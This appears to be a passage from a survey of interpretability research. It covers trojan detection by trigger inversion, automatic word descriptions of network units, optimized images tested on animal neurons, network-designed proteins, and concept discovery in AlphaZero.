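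Trigger inversion is a clear example of a program using a synthetic image. TopoTrigger reconstructs several candidate triggers for each network. A program then measures each trigger's color, shape and number of separate pieces, and how often it changes the classifier's answer. A second network uses these measurements to estimate the probability of a trojan. TopoTrigger's developers used trigger inversion to reach AUCs of 0.88 to 0.93 in three image-classification rounds in 2020 and 2021.

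TopoTrigger also has an unusual prior, which favors triggers with few separate pieces and rewards differences among the candidate triggers. Both terms improved detection. The prior is meant to help a program detect planted faults accurately, whether or not people can recognize the images.

The program doesn't have to recognize what a trigger depicts, because a compact patch that reliably changes the classifier's answer is suspicious whether it shows a fork or a meaningless blob. Another method, K-Arm, relies mainly on how small a trigger can get and how quickly it shrinks during optimization. These detectors use information from both the synthetic image and the source network's response to it, but they don't identify the trigger as FEUD's captions do.

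Clean networks cause false alarms because they too learn shortcuts that a small patch can exploit. A method called Ex-Ray tries to filter out the false alarms automatically. It compares how a reconstructed trigger changes the network's internal activations with the normal differences between the two classes involved. If they largely match, it treats the trigger as a natural feature. Adding Ex-Ray improved the accuracy of one existing detector by 17 to 41 percent.

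Weight analysis generally gives only a probability, while trigger inversion also produces an image that someone can examine. But reconstructed triggers often have no identifiable features, or combine features in ways that people can't recognize. FEUD captions and redraws the triggers for that reason, to give people trying to repair the network information they can use.

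## Programs that describe units in words

FEUD captioned patches that fool a classifier. Other programs apply the same idea to any unit in a network, which is useful because a large network has far more units than people could examine. Most of these programs collect images that activate the unit, have a model describe what the images share, and score the description by how well it predicts the unit's activation on new images. The scoring doesn't require a person to read the description.

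### One feature from start to finish

In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) ran all three steps on the features of sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder converts a layer's activations into a longer list of features, only a few of which are active at once, and can rebuild the original activations from it. Many neurons respond to several things, and researchers hope that each feature responds to only one.

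For feature 2174 of one such autoencoder, a program picked the ten photographs with the highest average activation and divided each into a 4 by 4 grid. A captioning model, LLaVA 1.5, described the textures, shapes and colors in each square. The language model Gemma then received the captions for five of the photographs, along with the feature's activation in each square on a scale from 0 to 10, and concluded, in essence, that the feature responds to branches.

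To test this description, the researchers gave it back to Gemma with captions from the other five photographs and from five random ones, and had Gemma predict the activations square by square. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations, so useless predictions get about 0.

A made-up photograph with only four squares shows how the score separates a good description from a vague one.

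| | Branch | Branch and sky | Leaves | Sky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual activation | 10 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Predicted from "branches" | 9 | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| Predicted from "plants" | 8 | 8 | 8 | 0 |

The correlation is 0.98 for "branches" and 0.52 for "plants". Both words fit the square with the strongest activation, but "plants" wrongly predicts a response to leaves.

For the real feature, Gemma scored 0.66 on a scale simplified to allow comparison with people. People who did the same task with the photographs themselves averaged 0.51. On a feature for water, Gemma scored 0.88 and people 0.63. Most of the people had trouble predicting the activations even though they named both features correctly.

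These two features were much easier than most. Chiaburu and colleagues tested 27 combinations of autoencoder, network and photograph collection, and the average score ranged from 0.02 to 0.43. In one setup, Gemma averaged 0.35 with the right captions and −0.01 when the researchers shuffled the captions among the squares, so even the modest scores reflect something about the features. The low scores may be partly due to LLaVA 1.5, which dates from 2023, because Gemma could not use any detail that the captions left out.

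### Describing natural examples

Most systems that describe units in words start from photographs. MILAN uses a captioning model to write a free-form description of the image regions that activate a unit. CLIP-Dissect uses CLIP to pick, from a fixed list, the word that best matches the unit's responses to a set of photographs. FALCON also compares photographs that activate the unit strongly with ones that activate it weakly, which helps it discard words that fit both.

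Photographs often show several things together, such as a lawn mower on grass, which is a problem for all of these programs. Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026) deal with this in *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* by having an image generator draw what the description says. A program then counts how many of the drawings activate the unit more strongly than 99 percent of ordinary photographs do. If the description had nothing to do with the unit, about 1 percent of the drawings should pass this test.

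For neuron 162 of a ResNet-18, the photographs suggested two descriptions, a curly, dense coat and small round beards. Of the images generated from the first description, 98 percent passed, compared with 26 percent for the second. The neuron apparently responds to the coat, and the second description probably arose because the beards appear in the same photographs.

On a ResNet-50, the average pass rate was 46 percent for both MILAN and FALCON and 58 percent for CLIP-Dissect. Ji and colleagues report 86 percent for their own method, but filtering inflates that figure. Their program first drops neurons that have no clear preference, then discards descriptions with a below-average pass rate and averages the rest. Without the second filter, the average was 73 percent, which is still an improvement. The check also depends on which images the generator can produce. On a network trained on satellite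 photographs, pass rates were lower for every method tested because the generated images looked little like real satellite photographs.

MAIA (2024) runs such checks while it is still forming a description. It gives a language model tools that include an image generator and an image editor. The model can generate a picture, measure the unit's response, edit the picture and measure again, then use the result to choose the next test. To find out whether the unit responds to the mower or the grass, it could remove the grass and see whether the activation falls. The model chooses each change itself instead of following a gradient, as activation maximization does, so it can only test ideas that it can put into words.

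### Describing optimized images

*DEXTER* (Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to automatic reading of feature visualizations. The program performs activation maximization by adjusting the words of a prompt instead of the pixels of an image. A small language model fills in the blanks in a sentence, and Stable Diffusion draws the result. The program runs the picture through the classifier, then works backward through the image generator to adjust only a list of numbers that influences which words the language model picks. To explain a class, the program generates 50 images this way, a vision-language model captions each one, and another copy of that model turns the captions into a written report.

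The image generator is a very strong prior here. Carnemolla and colleagues compared their optimized prompts with plain class names on 30 ImageNet classes. For the 15 classes where the targeted features belonged to the object itself, 86% of images generated from class names activated the class, compared with 88% for optimized prompts. Optimization helped much more for the 15 classes with incidental features, such as a typical background, where it raised the rate from 43% to 63%. For "dog sled", none of the five most active features in the layer before the class scores showed a sled, but a generator given only the class name would probably draw one.

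They also tried to recover a known bias. They trained classifiers to tell faces of people in their twenties from those of people in their fifties. In one case, the training data had too many men in the younger group and too many women in the older. People who knew about the biases gave the reports an average rating of 4.0 out of 5. Because knowing what a report should contain makes it easier to rate highly, this is weak evidence that the reports would have revealed the bias to someone who did not know about it. In a more useful check, the researchers added the main visual cue from each report to the image prompt, and the classifier's activation rose.

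In the same experiment, they compared synthetic images with natural ones by writing a second set of reports from training photographs, using the same captioning and report-writing steps. A program that measures similarity of meaning gave the two sets an average similarity of 0.90, where 1 means identical, so the describer reached much the same conclusions without the photographs. But two reports about age and faces would have a lot in common anyway, and agreement doesn't show which report is more accurate. The reports also described whole classes rather than individual units. A stricter comparison would give a describer both kinds of image for the same units and score its descriptions by prediction.

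One experiment with DEXTER used the words without a person having to read them. CelebA is a collection of photographs of celebrities in which few of the blond people are men, and a classifier trained on it in the usual way had an accuracy of 48 percent on its worst group. DEXTER found words that activated each class, CLIP used them to sort the training photographs into groups, and a new classifier was trained with extra weight on the groups with low accuracy. Its accuracy on its worst group was 91 percent, compared with at most 90 percent for methods that found the groups by examining the training data. What the first classifier had learned, expressed in images and words, helped to train a better one, though CLIP used the words rather than the images to sort the photographs.

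Zhou and colleagues doubt that prompts can do as well for units inside a network, because a prompt can steer a generator only toward things that words describe, and many features are too fine-grained or too mixed to describe. Their method instead pushes the image toward higher activation at every step as a diffusion model generates it from noise. They compared it on 100 features of DINOv3 with MACO and DiffExplainer, a predecessor of DEXTER that also optimizes prompts. Four people and two AI models, GPT-5.4 and a small version of Gemini, looked at four images at a time, described what the images had in common and rated how clear it was from 1 to 4.

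| Method | People | GPT-5.4 | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| MACO | 1.92 | 2.09 | 2.57 |
| DiffExplainer | 1.95 | 2.14 | 1.90 |
| Zhou and colleagues | 2.92 | 2.90 | 3.09 |

This is automatic reading of feature visualizations, since a model described MACO's pictures directly. People and models agreed about which method was best. But the ratings measure how clear an image seemed, and in the study by Colin and colleagues, people felt most confident about the features they located least accurately. Someone would still have to test whether GPT-5.4's descriptions predict activations. The table also compares image synthesis methods only with each other, not with photographs.

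### A description without a picture

Software can also describe a unit without a picture of what it responds to. A vision-language model joins an image network to a language model, so changing the image network's activations can change the model's text output. Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, gave such a model a blank white image. They added the direction of one sparse autoencoder feature to the activations at every position in a middle layer of the image network, then asked the language model to describe the image.

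This method needs only the blank input to produce a description, not a picture of the feature, though the researchers used photographs to train the autoencoder and images to score the descriptions. For one of the scores, an image generator drew each description, and a program estimated the probability that such a drawing activates the feature more than a random photograph does. Guessing gives a score of 0.5. The table shows this score for two vision-language models, with the active regions highlighted in the photographs.

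| What the language model received | Gemma 3 | InternVL3 |
|---|---|---|
| Blank image with the feature added | 0.675 | 0.655 |
| Top five photographs | 0.791 | 0.775 |
| Top five photographs with the feature added | 0.838 | 0.833 |

Photographs gave better descriptions than the feature alone, and combining the two gave the best ones. In a separate test on 1,000 features, adding random directions of the same strength produced a score of 0.44, so the useful words came from the feature itself. Descriptions improved with the size of the language model. But when the largest model received the blank image with nothing added, it described a stylized bird in flight, while two smaller models correctly described white space.

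The blank image has no background to confuse the description. For one feature, the photographs led to "Bird perched on a branch amidst blossoms", while the blank image led to a description of thin branches with dark berries. Ferrando and colleagues looked at the 300 features on which the two methods differed most on another score, which measures how well a description locates the feature within a photograph. With InternVL3 and highlighted photographs, 125 features that the blank-image method assigned to the background were assigned to animals instead. When the researchers covered everything except the active regions, that number fell to 19, so much of the confusion came from the surroundings in the photographs.

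The method works only if the network under study already has a language model attached, which an ordinary ResNet-50 does not. Feature visualizations have one practical advantage over this more direct method: they can be given to any model that accepts images.

### Are features easier to describe than neurons?

Many of these systems use sparse autoencoders, on the assumption that features are easier to understand than neurons. In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, the researchers and 16 non-experts rated samples of both without knowing which were which. Both groups found the features clearer in every layer. The researchers then labeled about 6,600 features by hand instead of using a program based on CLIP, because such programs depend on a list of concepts chosen in advance. Some features in the middle layers responded to things that few lists would include,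 such as the space between two objects.

The low scores found by Chiaburu and colleagues suggest the opposite, but the study did not compare features with neurons. Its standard autoencoders were also not very sparse, with about half of the features active at once, which makes it less surprising that the features were hard to describe. The type with under 1 percent active scored somewhat better, at 0.28 to 0.43. But a third type, with about 20 percent active, scored worst, so sparsity alone doesn't explain the results. Across all the autoencoders, the description score did not correlate strongly with any of the usual measures of quality, including how accurately the autoencoder rebuilds the original activations.

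### Estimating what people would understand

A program can also skip the description and estimate how well people would understand a unit. The 2023 study by Zimmermann and colleagues supplied more than 130,000 answers for testing such a program, but simple guesses about what makes a unit easy to understand had failed. For example, people's scores had no meaningful relation to how rarely a unit activates.

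In 2024, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, replaced the participants with a program that compares images. The task is the familiar choice between two photographs. For each photograph q, the program computes

Δ(q) = average similarity to the strongly activating references − average similarity to the weakly activating ones

The photograph with the larger Δ is the program's choice. Its probability of being right is

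p = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(Δ₊ − Δ₋)))

where Δ₊ belongs to the photograph that really activates the unit and Δ₋ to the other. The researchers set α with human scores for 5 percent of the units. Suppose Δ₊ is 0.2, Δ₋ is −0.1 and α is 6. Then p is 0.86. If the two photographs resembled the references equally well, p would be 0.5. A unit's score is the average of p over 20 such choices.

These scores had a correlation of 0.80 with people's scores for individual units. The highest correlation possible was about 0.82, because each human score rests on only about 30 answers. For averages over whole networks, the correlation was 0.98. The researchers also used the program to pick the units that should be easiest and hardest in two networks, and tested them on 236 new people. As predicted, people did better than usual on the easy units and worse on the hard ones.

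The program scored more than 70 million units in 835 networks, which would have cost over a billion dollars with human participants. On this measure, GoogLeNet was the easiest network to understand. More accurate classifiers tended to have lower scores (correlation −0.54). As a ResNet-50 trained, its scores rose sharply in the first pass through the data and then declined, perhaps because the network first learns simple features such as colors and later replaces them with more complicated ones.

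The program also produced mixed results for sparse autoencoders. In one GoogLeNet layer, their features scored about the same as the original units, which already scored 0.91. In a ResNet-50 layer with less clear units, the autoencoders raised the average score from 0.85 to as much as 0.92. Autoencoders may help most where the neurons are hard to understand to begin with, which would fit the results for vision transformers.

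Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the comparison with feature visualizations as the references. The program's scores still followed people's closely, with a correlation of 0.95 across networks. But its scores were lower than with natural examples, with network averages of roughly 0.55 to 0.7 instead of roughly 0.6 to 0.9. The program kept the settings it used for photographs, which may exaggerate the gap. Even so, without anyone looking at the pictures, it matched synthetic pictures to real photographs and predicted better than chance which photograph activates a unit.

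This falls short of understanding, because the program never examines how a unit works. It measures whether the photographs that strongly activate the unit look like the references, so it can succeed by elimination, as Colin and colleagues found that people do. A high score means that people would probably pass the same flawed test. The researchers warn that optimizing for the score could produce networks that score well but remain hard to understand. According to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Mechanistic Interpretability*, the group is nevertheless working on using the score during training to make networks easier to understand.

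*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) describes computed measures of how clear a unit's examples are and how many different concepts they show, and reports that these measures often did better than the human participants in its studies.

### The people in the training data

One could object that these programs still need human interpretation and merely get it in advance, from their training data. MILAN learned from descriptions that people wrote, CLIP from pictures with human captions, and Gemma from vast amounts of human text. The image comparison in the 2024 estimate uses DreamSim, a similarity measure adjusted to match people's judgments.

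The objection is right about where the programs got their skills. But the people who wrote those captions could not have told the programs that feature 2174 responds to branches, because they had never encountered it. A program can check that fact by comparing predictions with activations, without relying on anyone's opinion of the description. The controls also show that general knowledge of language and pictures is not enough. Gemma had the same knowledge when the captions were shuffled, and it scored zero. The same goes for the vision-language model that received random directions.

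Scoring by prediction can overrate a description. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026), a paper on language models, finds shortcuts in public evaluation data that can inflate the scores of automatic explanations. If half the test images are top examples and the rest are random, a vague description such as "plants" might also score fairly well for a feature that detects branches, because it can help tell the two groups apart.

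Human captions limit what a describer can find. In the study by Chiaburu and colleagues, Gemma's explanations often used generic words, and a feature with no common name could get a low score even if it responded very consistently. The relabeled photographs of Ilyas and colleagues are an extreme case, because a describer trained on human captions would presumably name the animal or vehicle that people see in them and miss the faint pattern that a new classifier learned from. If a describer finds nothing in a picture, another kind of program might still use it.

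## Optimized inputs tested on brain cells and proteins

In most of the tests so far, a second network evaluated the optimized image, and that network had often been trained on the same photographs as the source network. Neuroscientists and protein designers can run a more independent test. They use a network to optimize an input, then show the image to an animal or have bacteria make the protein, and use an instrument to measure whether it has the effect the network predicted.

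### Images for neurons in a living brain

Researchers were searching for the picture that best excites a brain cell before activation maximization existed. As Nguyen and colleagues recount, in the 1950s Hubel and Wiesel showed pictures to a cat while recording from its visual cortex, and found a cell that fired strongly for a bar of light at certain positions and angles.

An experimenter can try only a few thousand pictures on an animal, and can't compute a gradient without knowing all the connections that lead to the cell. A network that imitates the cell gets around both problems. The procedure has four steps:

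1. Record many neurons while the animal looks at thousands of photographs.
2. Train a network to predict each neuron's response to a photograph.
3. Run activation maximization on the network's output for one neuron.
4. Show the finished image to the animal and record the same neuron again.

Walker, Sinz and colleagues (2019), in *Inception loops discover what excites neurons most using deep predictive models*, did this with five awake mice. They recorded more than 2,000 neurons per mouse in the primary visual cortex, or V1, the first area of the cortex to process what the eyes see. Each mouse viewed 5,100 photographs for half a second apiece. They then trained a small convolutional network to predict the responses. They also gave the network the mouse's eye position, pupil size and running, because these affect how strongly the neurons respond.

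The researchers picked 150 neurons per mouse whose responses the network predicted reasonably well and optimized an image for each, starting from noise. The optimized images had sharp corners, checkerboards and curved strokes, unlike the patch of blurred stripes that standard models of V1 imply is best. Over the following days, the mice saw these images along with several kinds of comparison image, all matched for brightness and contrast. In the table, "clearly" means the difference was statistically significant.

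| Comparison image | Neurons | Optimized image stronger | Clearly stronger | Clearly weaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image from a linear model of the neuron | 750 | 569 | 228 | 10 |
| Best striped patch | 150 | 131 | 93 | 2 |
| Best photograph, cropped to match | 150 | 114 | 52 | 11 |
| The same photograph, uncropped | 150 | 102 | 62 | 11 |

The researchers looked for the best photographs in a new set of 5,000. The optimized image beat the cropped photograph for about three quarters of the neurons, but for more than half of them the difference was too small to be sure of. A larger search might also have found stronger photographs. Even so, the network's predictions held for images unlike any of the photographs it was trained on. The best photographs also closely resembled the optimized images, which suggests that the odd corners and strokes were not just noise from the optimization.

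Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo (2019), in *Neural Population Control via Deep Image Synthesis*, used the same procedure in macaque monkeys. They recorded from V4, an area in the middle of the visual system, and modeled each recording site using the internal activations of an image classifier. Their images drove the targeted sites to higher activity than natural images did. They also controlled whole groups of sites independently of one another, and described this level of control as unprecedented but "not yet perfect".

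The comparison with natural images was limited, though. According to *How well do models of visual cortex generalize*, which reuses the recordings, the natural set was 640 gray pictures of computer-drawn objects pasted onto unrelated backgrounds. Real photographs, or more pictures, might have excited the sites more than these did.

The team did not think anyone had to understand the model before using it. "Whether you understand how the model works or not, it's already useful," one researcher said in Neuroscience News' *Artificial neural networks can be used to drive brain activity*.

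### Images evolved without a model of the neuron

An image optimized on a fitted network can fail because the network imitates the neuron poorly. Ponce, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Evolving Images for Visual Neurons Using a Deep Generative Network*, avoided this problem by replacing the fitted network with live recordings from the inferior temporal cortex, a late visual area, in six macaques.

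The images came from a generator that was trained on ImageNet and that Nguyen and colleagues had already used for activation maximization. Each experiment began with 40 images of random gray textures. A program ranked the images by how strongly the neuron fired, kept the codes for the top ten, and made 30 new codes by mixing and randomly altering existing ones, favoring those that had produced strong responses. The generator turned these 40 codes into the next set of images. The process repeated for up to 250 rounds, or for as long as the monkey would look at the screen.

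The responses rose significantly in 45 of 46 experiments. The researchers then compared the strongest response to an evolved image with the strongest response to a natural one. The two differed significantly in 25 experiments, and the evolved image produced the stronger response in 24 of those. At one site where photographs produced slightly stronger responses, the most effective ones showed a member of the animal-care staff in a protective mask and gown.

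Some of the evolved images that excited the neurons looked a little like monkey faces or bodies, while others looked like nothing people could name. Ponce and colleagues also mention evolved images that excited neurons more than images optimized on a network model of the neuron did, so the fitted models probably miss part of what excites these cells.

A program could use the evolved images to predict how a neuron would respond to new photographs, without a person having to interpret the images. It ran an evolved image through AlexNet, an early ImageNet classifier, and ranked a large collection of photographs by how similar their activations were to those of the evolved image. It then selected the ten most similar photographs, ten from the middle of the ranking and the ten least similar. The researchers tested this on a few neurons in each of three monkeys, and the neurons responded more to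 the most similar photographs than to the others.

One of the neuron's best photographs might also have worked as a search query. The information about the neuron came from the neuron itself, since no network had learned to imitate it. The experiment is therefore evidence that a picture can store usable facts about a unit, but not that it can carry a network's knowledge outside the network.

### Describing monkey neurons in words

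Lad, Franke and colleagues (2026), in *Letting the Neural Code Speak*, used an automatic method to describe what 438 neurons in macaque V1 and 205 in V4 respond to. They started with 1.2 million ImageNet photographs. A network fitted to the recordings predicted each neuron's response to every photograph, and a program selected the 15 with the highest predictions and, for neurons with enough baseline activity, the 15 with the lowest. The language model Gemini 3.0 Pro then captioned the selected photographs and summarized what each set had in common. One V4 neuron, for instance, apparently responds to glossy, round, eye-like shapes.

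To check a description, the researchers had an image generator draw new pictures from it. A program then shifted, rotated and rescaled the pictures to find the strongest effect, because the descriptions specified what should appear better than where. They counted a description as successful if the best picture reached the top 5 percent of the neuron's predicted responses to photographs, or the bottom 5 percent for a description of what suppresses the neuron. As a control, they shifted and rotated random photographs in the same way.

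| Neurons and aim | Pictures from the description (%) | Random photographs (%) |
|---|---|---|
| V4, raise the response | 96.1 | 8.8 |
| V4, lower the response | 97.6 | 13.3 |
| V1, raise the response | 96.1 | 8.1 |
| V1, lower the response | 56.6 | 23.5 |

The gap between the columns shows that the descriptions contain information about the fitted network. It is less certain that they are true of the monkeys' neurons, because the researchers tested the pictures only on that network, not on monkeys. They also left out neurons that the network predicted poorly, which removed almost half of those recorded in V4. Gemini, the image generator and the V4 model had all learned from similar photographs, so their outputs may match one another more closely than they would match a brain's responses.

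Reaching the top 5 percent is also fairly easy. A picture can do so and still excite the neuron much less than the 15 photographs the description is based on. The drawings of eye-like shapes did not show that the neuron responds to these shapes against any background color.

### Proteins from a structure-prediction network

A protein is a chain of amino acids, which come in 20 common kinds, and most proteins fold into a particular shape. Structure-prediction networks predict this shape from the sequence of amino acids. In *De novo protein design by deep network hallucination*, Anishchenko, Pellock and colleagues (2021) asked whether such a network holds enough information to generate new proteins that fold. They took the idea from DeepDream.

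Their network, trRosetta, had learned from natural proteins. For every pair of amino acids in a chain, it predicts probabilities for the distance between them and for several angles. A random sequence produces a blurry prediction in which many distances seem possible, while a sequence that folds well usually produces a sharp one. The researchers therefore searched for sequences that maximize

F = KL(P‖Q) − KL(f‖f₀)

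P is trRosetta's prediction, and Q is a generic prediction from a second network that receives only the length of the chain. In the second term, f is the share of each amino acid in the sequence and f₀ is its usual share in known protein structures. The formula has the same form as a(x) − λR(x), with sharpness in place of a unit's activation and a penalty for unusual composition.

Suppose the distance between two amino acids can fall into four ranges (trRosetta uses 37), and Q gives each range a probability of 25 percent. A blurry prediction of 30, 25, 25 and 20 percent adds only 0.01 to the first term. A sharp prediction of 97, 1, 1 and 1 percent adds 1.22.

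The search started from a random sequence of 100 amino acids. At each of 40,000 steps, a program replaced one amino acid at random and recomputed F. It always kept a change that raised F, and kept a change that lowered F with probability e^(−drop/T), where T is a number that shrinks during the search. At the start, a change that lowered F by 0.05 had a 61 percent chance of being kept, and by the end it had almost no chance. Accepting some of these changes early on helps the search move past sequences that no single replacement can improve.

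Activation maximization usually follows a gradient, but this program tried random replacements because amino acids, unlike pixels, can't change by small amounts. The goal was also looser, since nobody specified a shape. The nearest equivalent for images would be to optimize a picture until a classifier confidently assigned it to any one class.

The researchers generated 2,000 sequences that had little resemblance to natural ones. They ordered genes for 129 of them and put these into *E. coli* bacteria. Of the 129 proteins, 27 came out as single molecules or small clusters, and measurements with polarized light matched the predicted mix of coils and sheets. That test can't confirm a complete shape, so the team worked out the full structures of three proteins. On average, the backbones of two were within 1.8 and 2.5 angstroms of the predictions (an angstrom is a ten-billionth of a meter). The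 third was off by 3.7 angstroms overall, although each half matched better on its own.

A success rate of 21 percent is far above chance, because a random sequence is almost certain not to fold into a definite shape. "At no point did we guide the software toward a particular outcome," Anishchenko said in the Institute for Protein Design's *Deep learning dreams up new protein structures* (2021). That is true of the search, but people helped choose which designs to test. A program selected 297 high-scoring designs, and the researchers inspected these and rejected any with internal holes, large water-repelling patches on the surface or badly formed parts. Their expertise probably raised the success rate, but they used it only to remove designs, not to write sequences.

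### Proteins that attach to a target

BindCraft replaces this inspection with automatic filters. It designs binders, which are proteins that attach to a chosen target protein and are useful in drugs and sensors. In *One-shot Design of Functional Protein Binders with Bindcraft*, Pacesa, Nickel and Schellhaas (2025) report that 10 to 100 percent of the designs they tested worked, depending on the target. A Princeton lecture by McMahon (2026) gives the average as 46 percent. *Design Trade-Offs between Target Binding and Self-Association* reports that earlier methods generally had success rates below 1 percent, and researchers had to screen large numbers of designs in the laboratory.

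The method is closer to activation maximization than the trRosetta search was, because it uses a gradient. *Tools For Building Artificial Biological Nanostructures* explains that it starts from a random sequence and uses a version of the structure-prediction network AlphaFold2 to predict how the binder and the target fit together. It then adjusts the sequence along the gradient of AlphaFold2's confidence score for that prediction.

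However, the success rate reflects knowledge from several networks, not just AlphaFold2. *Ovo, an open-source ecosystem for de novo protein design* describes two further stages. A second network rewrites the parts of the binder that don't touch the target, to make the protein easier to produce and more soluble. The program then discards designs that fail a series of checks, including one by a version of AlphaFold2 that wasn't trained on pairs of proteins.

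The AI company Anthropic has removed people from more of the process. Its Claude models researched the targets, ran open-source design software and ranked the results. Two outside laboratories then made every design without changes. Of the 1,320 designs, 354 (27 percent) attached to their targets. Because the available software includes methods quite unlike activation maximization, this result is better evidence that people don't need to inspect the designs than that network optimization in particular works.

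### An effect is not an explanation

The protein experiments are hard to reconcile with the claim that an optimized input has no content until a person interprets it. Once the search was over, Anishchenko and colleagues no longer needed trRosetta. They could send a 100-letter string to a company that makes genes, and bacteria carrying the gene would make the protein. Almost no random string would have produced a folded protein, so the strings must have contained something the network had learned about folding.

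The images for mouse and monkey neurons were made in much the same way as feature visualizations, and they had the predicted effect on cells outside the network. The network had learned about those cells from recordings, and the images put that knowledge to use without anyone saying what they showed. Someone defending the claim could object to the protein example because a protein sequence isn't a picture and folding isn't reading, but the neuron experiments did use pictures.

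However, a successful test confirms a prediction about one input and doesn't give a general account of what a neuron or network computes. Walker and colleagues used each neuron's optimized image as a template, predicting that the neuron would respond more strongly to new pictures that matched it more closely. These predictions were less accurate than those based on the linear model's image, even though that image usually excited the neuron less. One might expect this result from the proof by Geirhos and colleagues that a function's highest point doesn't determine the rest of the function.

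Later experiments show some of what a single optimized image leaves out. *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* (2026) describes images that differ from a neuron's optimized image but still excite it strongly. Other images, made by changing the optimized image in random directions, were closer to it pixel by pixel but produced only 55 percent as much response. The neurons evidently tolerate some large changes but not some smaller ones, and the optimized image alone doesn't show which. *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* adds that many neurons in V1 and V4 respond at least somewhat to most images, and that particular features suppress them. An image that maximizes the response can't reveal those features.

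Lad and colleagues write that "prediction does not yield interpretation", and they mention protein structure prediction as another field with this problem. The folded proteins led to some general conclusions, but only after further study. For example, many of the designs clumped together, and the protein researchers suspected that water-repelling patches on the surface were the cause. trRosetta may have picked up these patches from natural proteins that attach to one another. When the researchers replaced the amino acids in the patches, several of the proteins separated into single molecules.

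They also found that the designs had more regular coils and sheets, and shorter loops, than natural proteins. In these respects the designs resembled the idealized proteins that experts design from physical principles, although trRosetta had learned only from natural ones. The bacteria could build a design without this analysis, but a laboratory test of one protein would not have revealed the pattern.

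## Learning from game-playing networks

Researchers learned some general facts about proteins by studying trRosetta's designs. Microscope AI is a proposal to make this kind of learning the main use of a network. Evan Hubinger (evhub) described it in the 2019 post on Chris Olah's views. Nick Cammarata, one of the curve-detector researchers, coined the name.

### Looking inside a network instead of letting it act

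Hubinger wrote that people working on AI safety had largely accepted the need to build agents, systems that take actions in the world. With microscope AI, developers would instead train a network only to predict data, inspect what it had learned, and use the findings to decide what to do. Hubinger compared this to getting the knowledge of languages that Google Translate needs to produce translations, rather than just the translations. He left open whether a person would apply the findings or whether this could happen "in some automated way", so the proposal is compatible with both sides of the dispute over whether feature visualizations are aids for human viewers or knowledge a machine can use.

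Olah thought microscopes would probably lose out to agents in practice. Olah also expected the concepts inside networks to become clearer as networks approached human ability, and then increasingly alien. When a commenter asked about AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go, Olah offered the "wild speculation" that it had abstractions human players lack, and hoped people could learn them with enough effort.

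Another commenter, Steven Byrnes, liked the proposal because a microscope would not model the consequences of its own outputs and so could not manipulate its users. But Byrnes hoped that researchers would also work out how the extracted features are related, especially which ones cause which, because people need to know this to plan anything. Byrnes wanted a tool that could search those causal links for a way to reach a desired result. Hubinger replied that Olah's team was working on relationships between features too.

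In a later review of the post, Daniel Filan proposed Go as a test case. Programs stronger than AlphaGo had been freely available for a couple of years, and players had learned a great deal from their moves and their estimates of who was winning. But Filan knew of no new Go knowledge that had come from the programs' internals, despite some research on visualizing them. Nobody seemed to know whether the programs had learned the mathematical theory of the late endgame, the one part of Go that people have fully worked out. Filan could not tell whether the method had failed or few people had tried it.

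### Finding a concept in AlphaZero

AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess without human games, by playing against itself. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that many human chess concepts can still be predicted from its activations. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a different chess network and identified human concepts with up to 85 percent accuracy from its early layers, but only 50 to 65 percent from deeper ones. Looking for known concepts can't show whether the deeper layers contain concepts that people lack or have just discarded information that the network no longer needed.

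Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025; preprint 2023), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts without starting from human ones. For each position, AlphaZero's network gives every possible move a probability and estimates who will win. A search then uses these outputs to explore how the game might continue, ending with one preferred line of play and many lines rated worse.

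The researchers recorded a layer's activations along the preferred line and along worse ones. They then looked for a direction v, a list of weights on the layer's neurons, that separates them:

minimize ‖v‖₁ such that v · zₜ⁺ ≥ v · zₜ⁻ at every step t

Here zₜ⁺ and zₜ⁻ are the activations after t moves of the preferred line and of a worse line. ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the weights' absolute values, and keeping it small leaves most of the weights at zero. Setting every weight to zero would satisfy the formula as written, so a working version must rule that out, for example by requiring the preferred line to score higher by a margin.

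Suppose a layer has three neurons and the margin is 1. At three successive steps, the preferred line's activations exceed the worse line's by (2, 1, 0), (2, −1, 1) and (2, 0, −1). The smallest solution is v = (0.5, 0, 0). It gives weight only to the first neuron, which is always more active for the preferred line. The second and third neurons get zero weight because each is sometimes more active for one line and sometimes for the other. The researchers also reversed the inequality to find things that the preferred line avoids, such as losing a piece.

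Meaningful directions of this kind are hard to find. One of the layers the researchers used has 16,384 neurons, and a few lines of play impose only a small number of constraints, so some direction will nearly always fit, but it may describe nothing beyond that one position. To improve the odds, they started from positions where two versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. The versions differed by 75 points on the Elo scale used to rate chess players, a gap at which the stronger side should score about 61 percent.

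### A filter that uses another network

Schut and colleagues kept a direction only if it could help teach another network. To find examples of the concept, a program ran AlphaZero's search on many other positions and kept those where the preferred line again scored higher along v at every step. It then split these examples at random into a training set and a test set.

The teacher was the finished AlphaZero, and the student was an earlier saved version of it. For each concept, the researchers used the latest version that chose the same best move as the teacher in fewer than 20 percent of the examples. This student could play chess but apparently had not learned the concept.

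The student then learned from the first set of examples by distillation, matching the teacher's move probabilities instead of class probabilities. The final score was the share of test positions on which the student and teacher picked the same best move. The student had not been trained on those positions, so it could not have memorized the answers.

A student might improve by imitating a stronger player on any positions, so the researchers trained a second copy of the student on random positions from AlphaZero's games, also with the teacher's probabilities. The copy trained on the concept's examples improved much more. After 50 passes through a small set of examples, students reached a level on the concept that took AlphaZero 10,000 to 250,000 rounds of self-play training.

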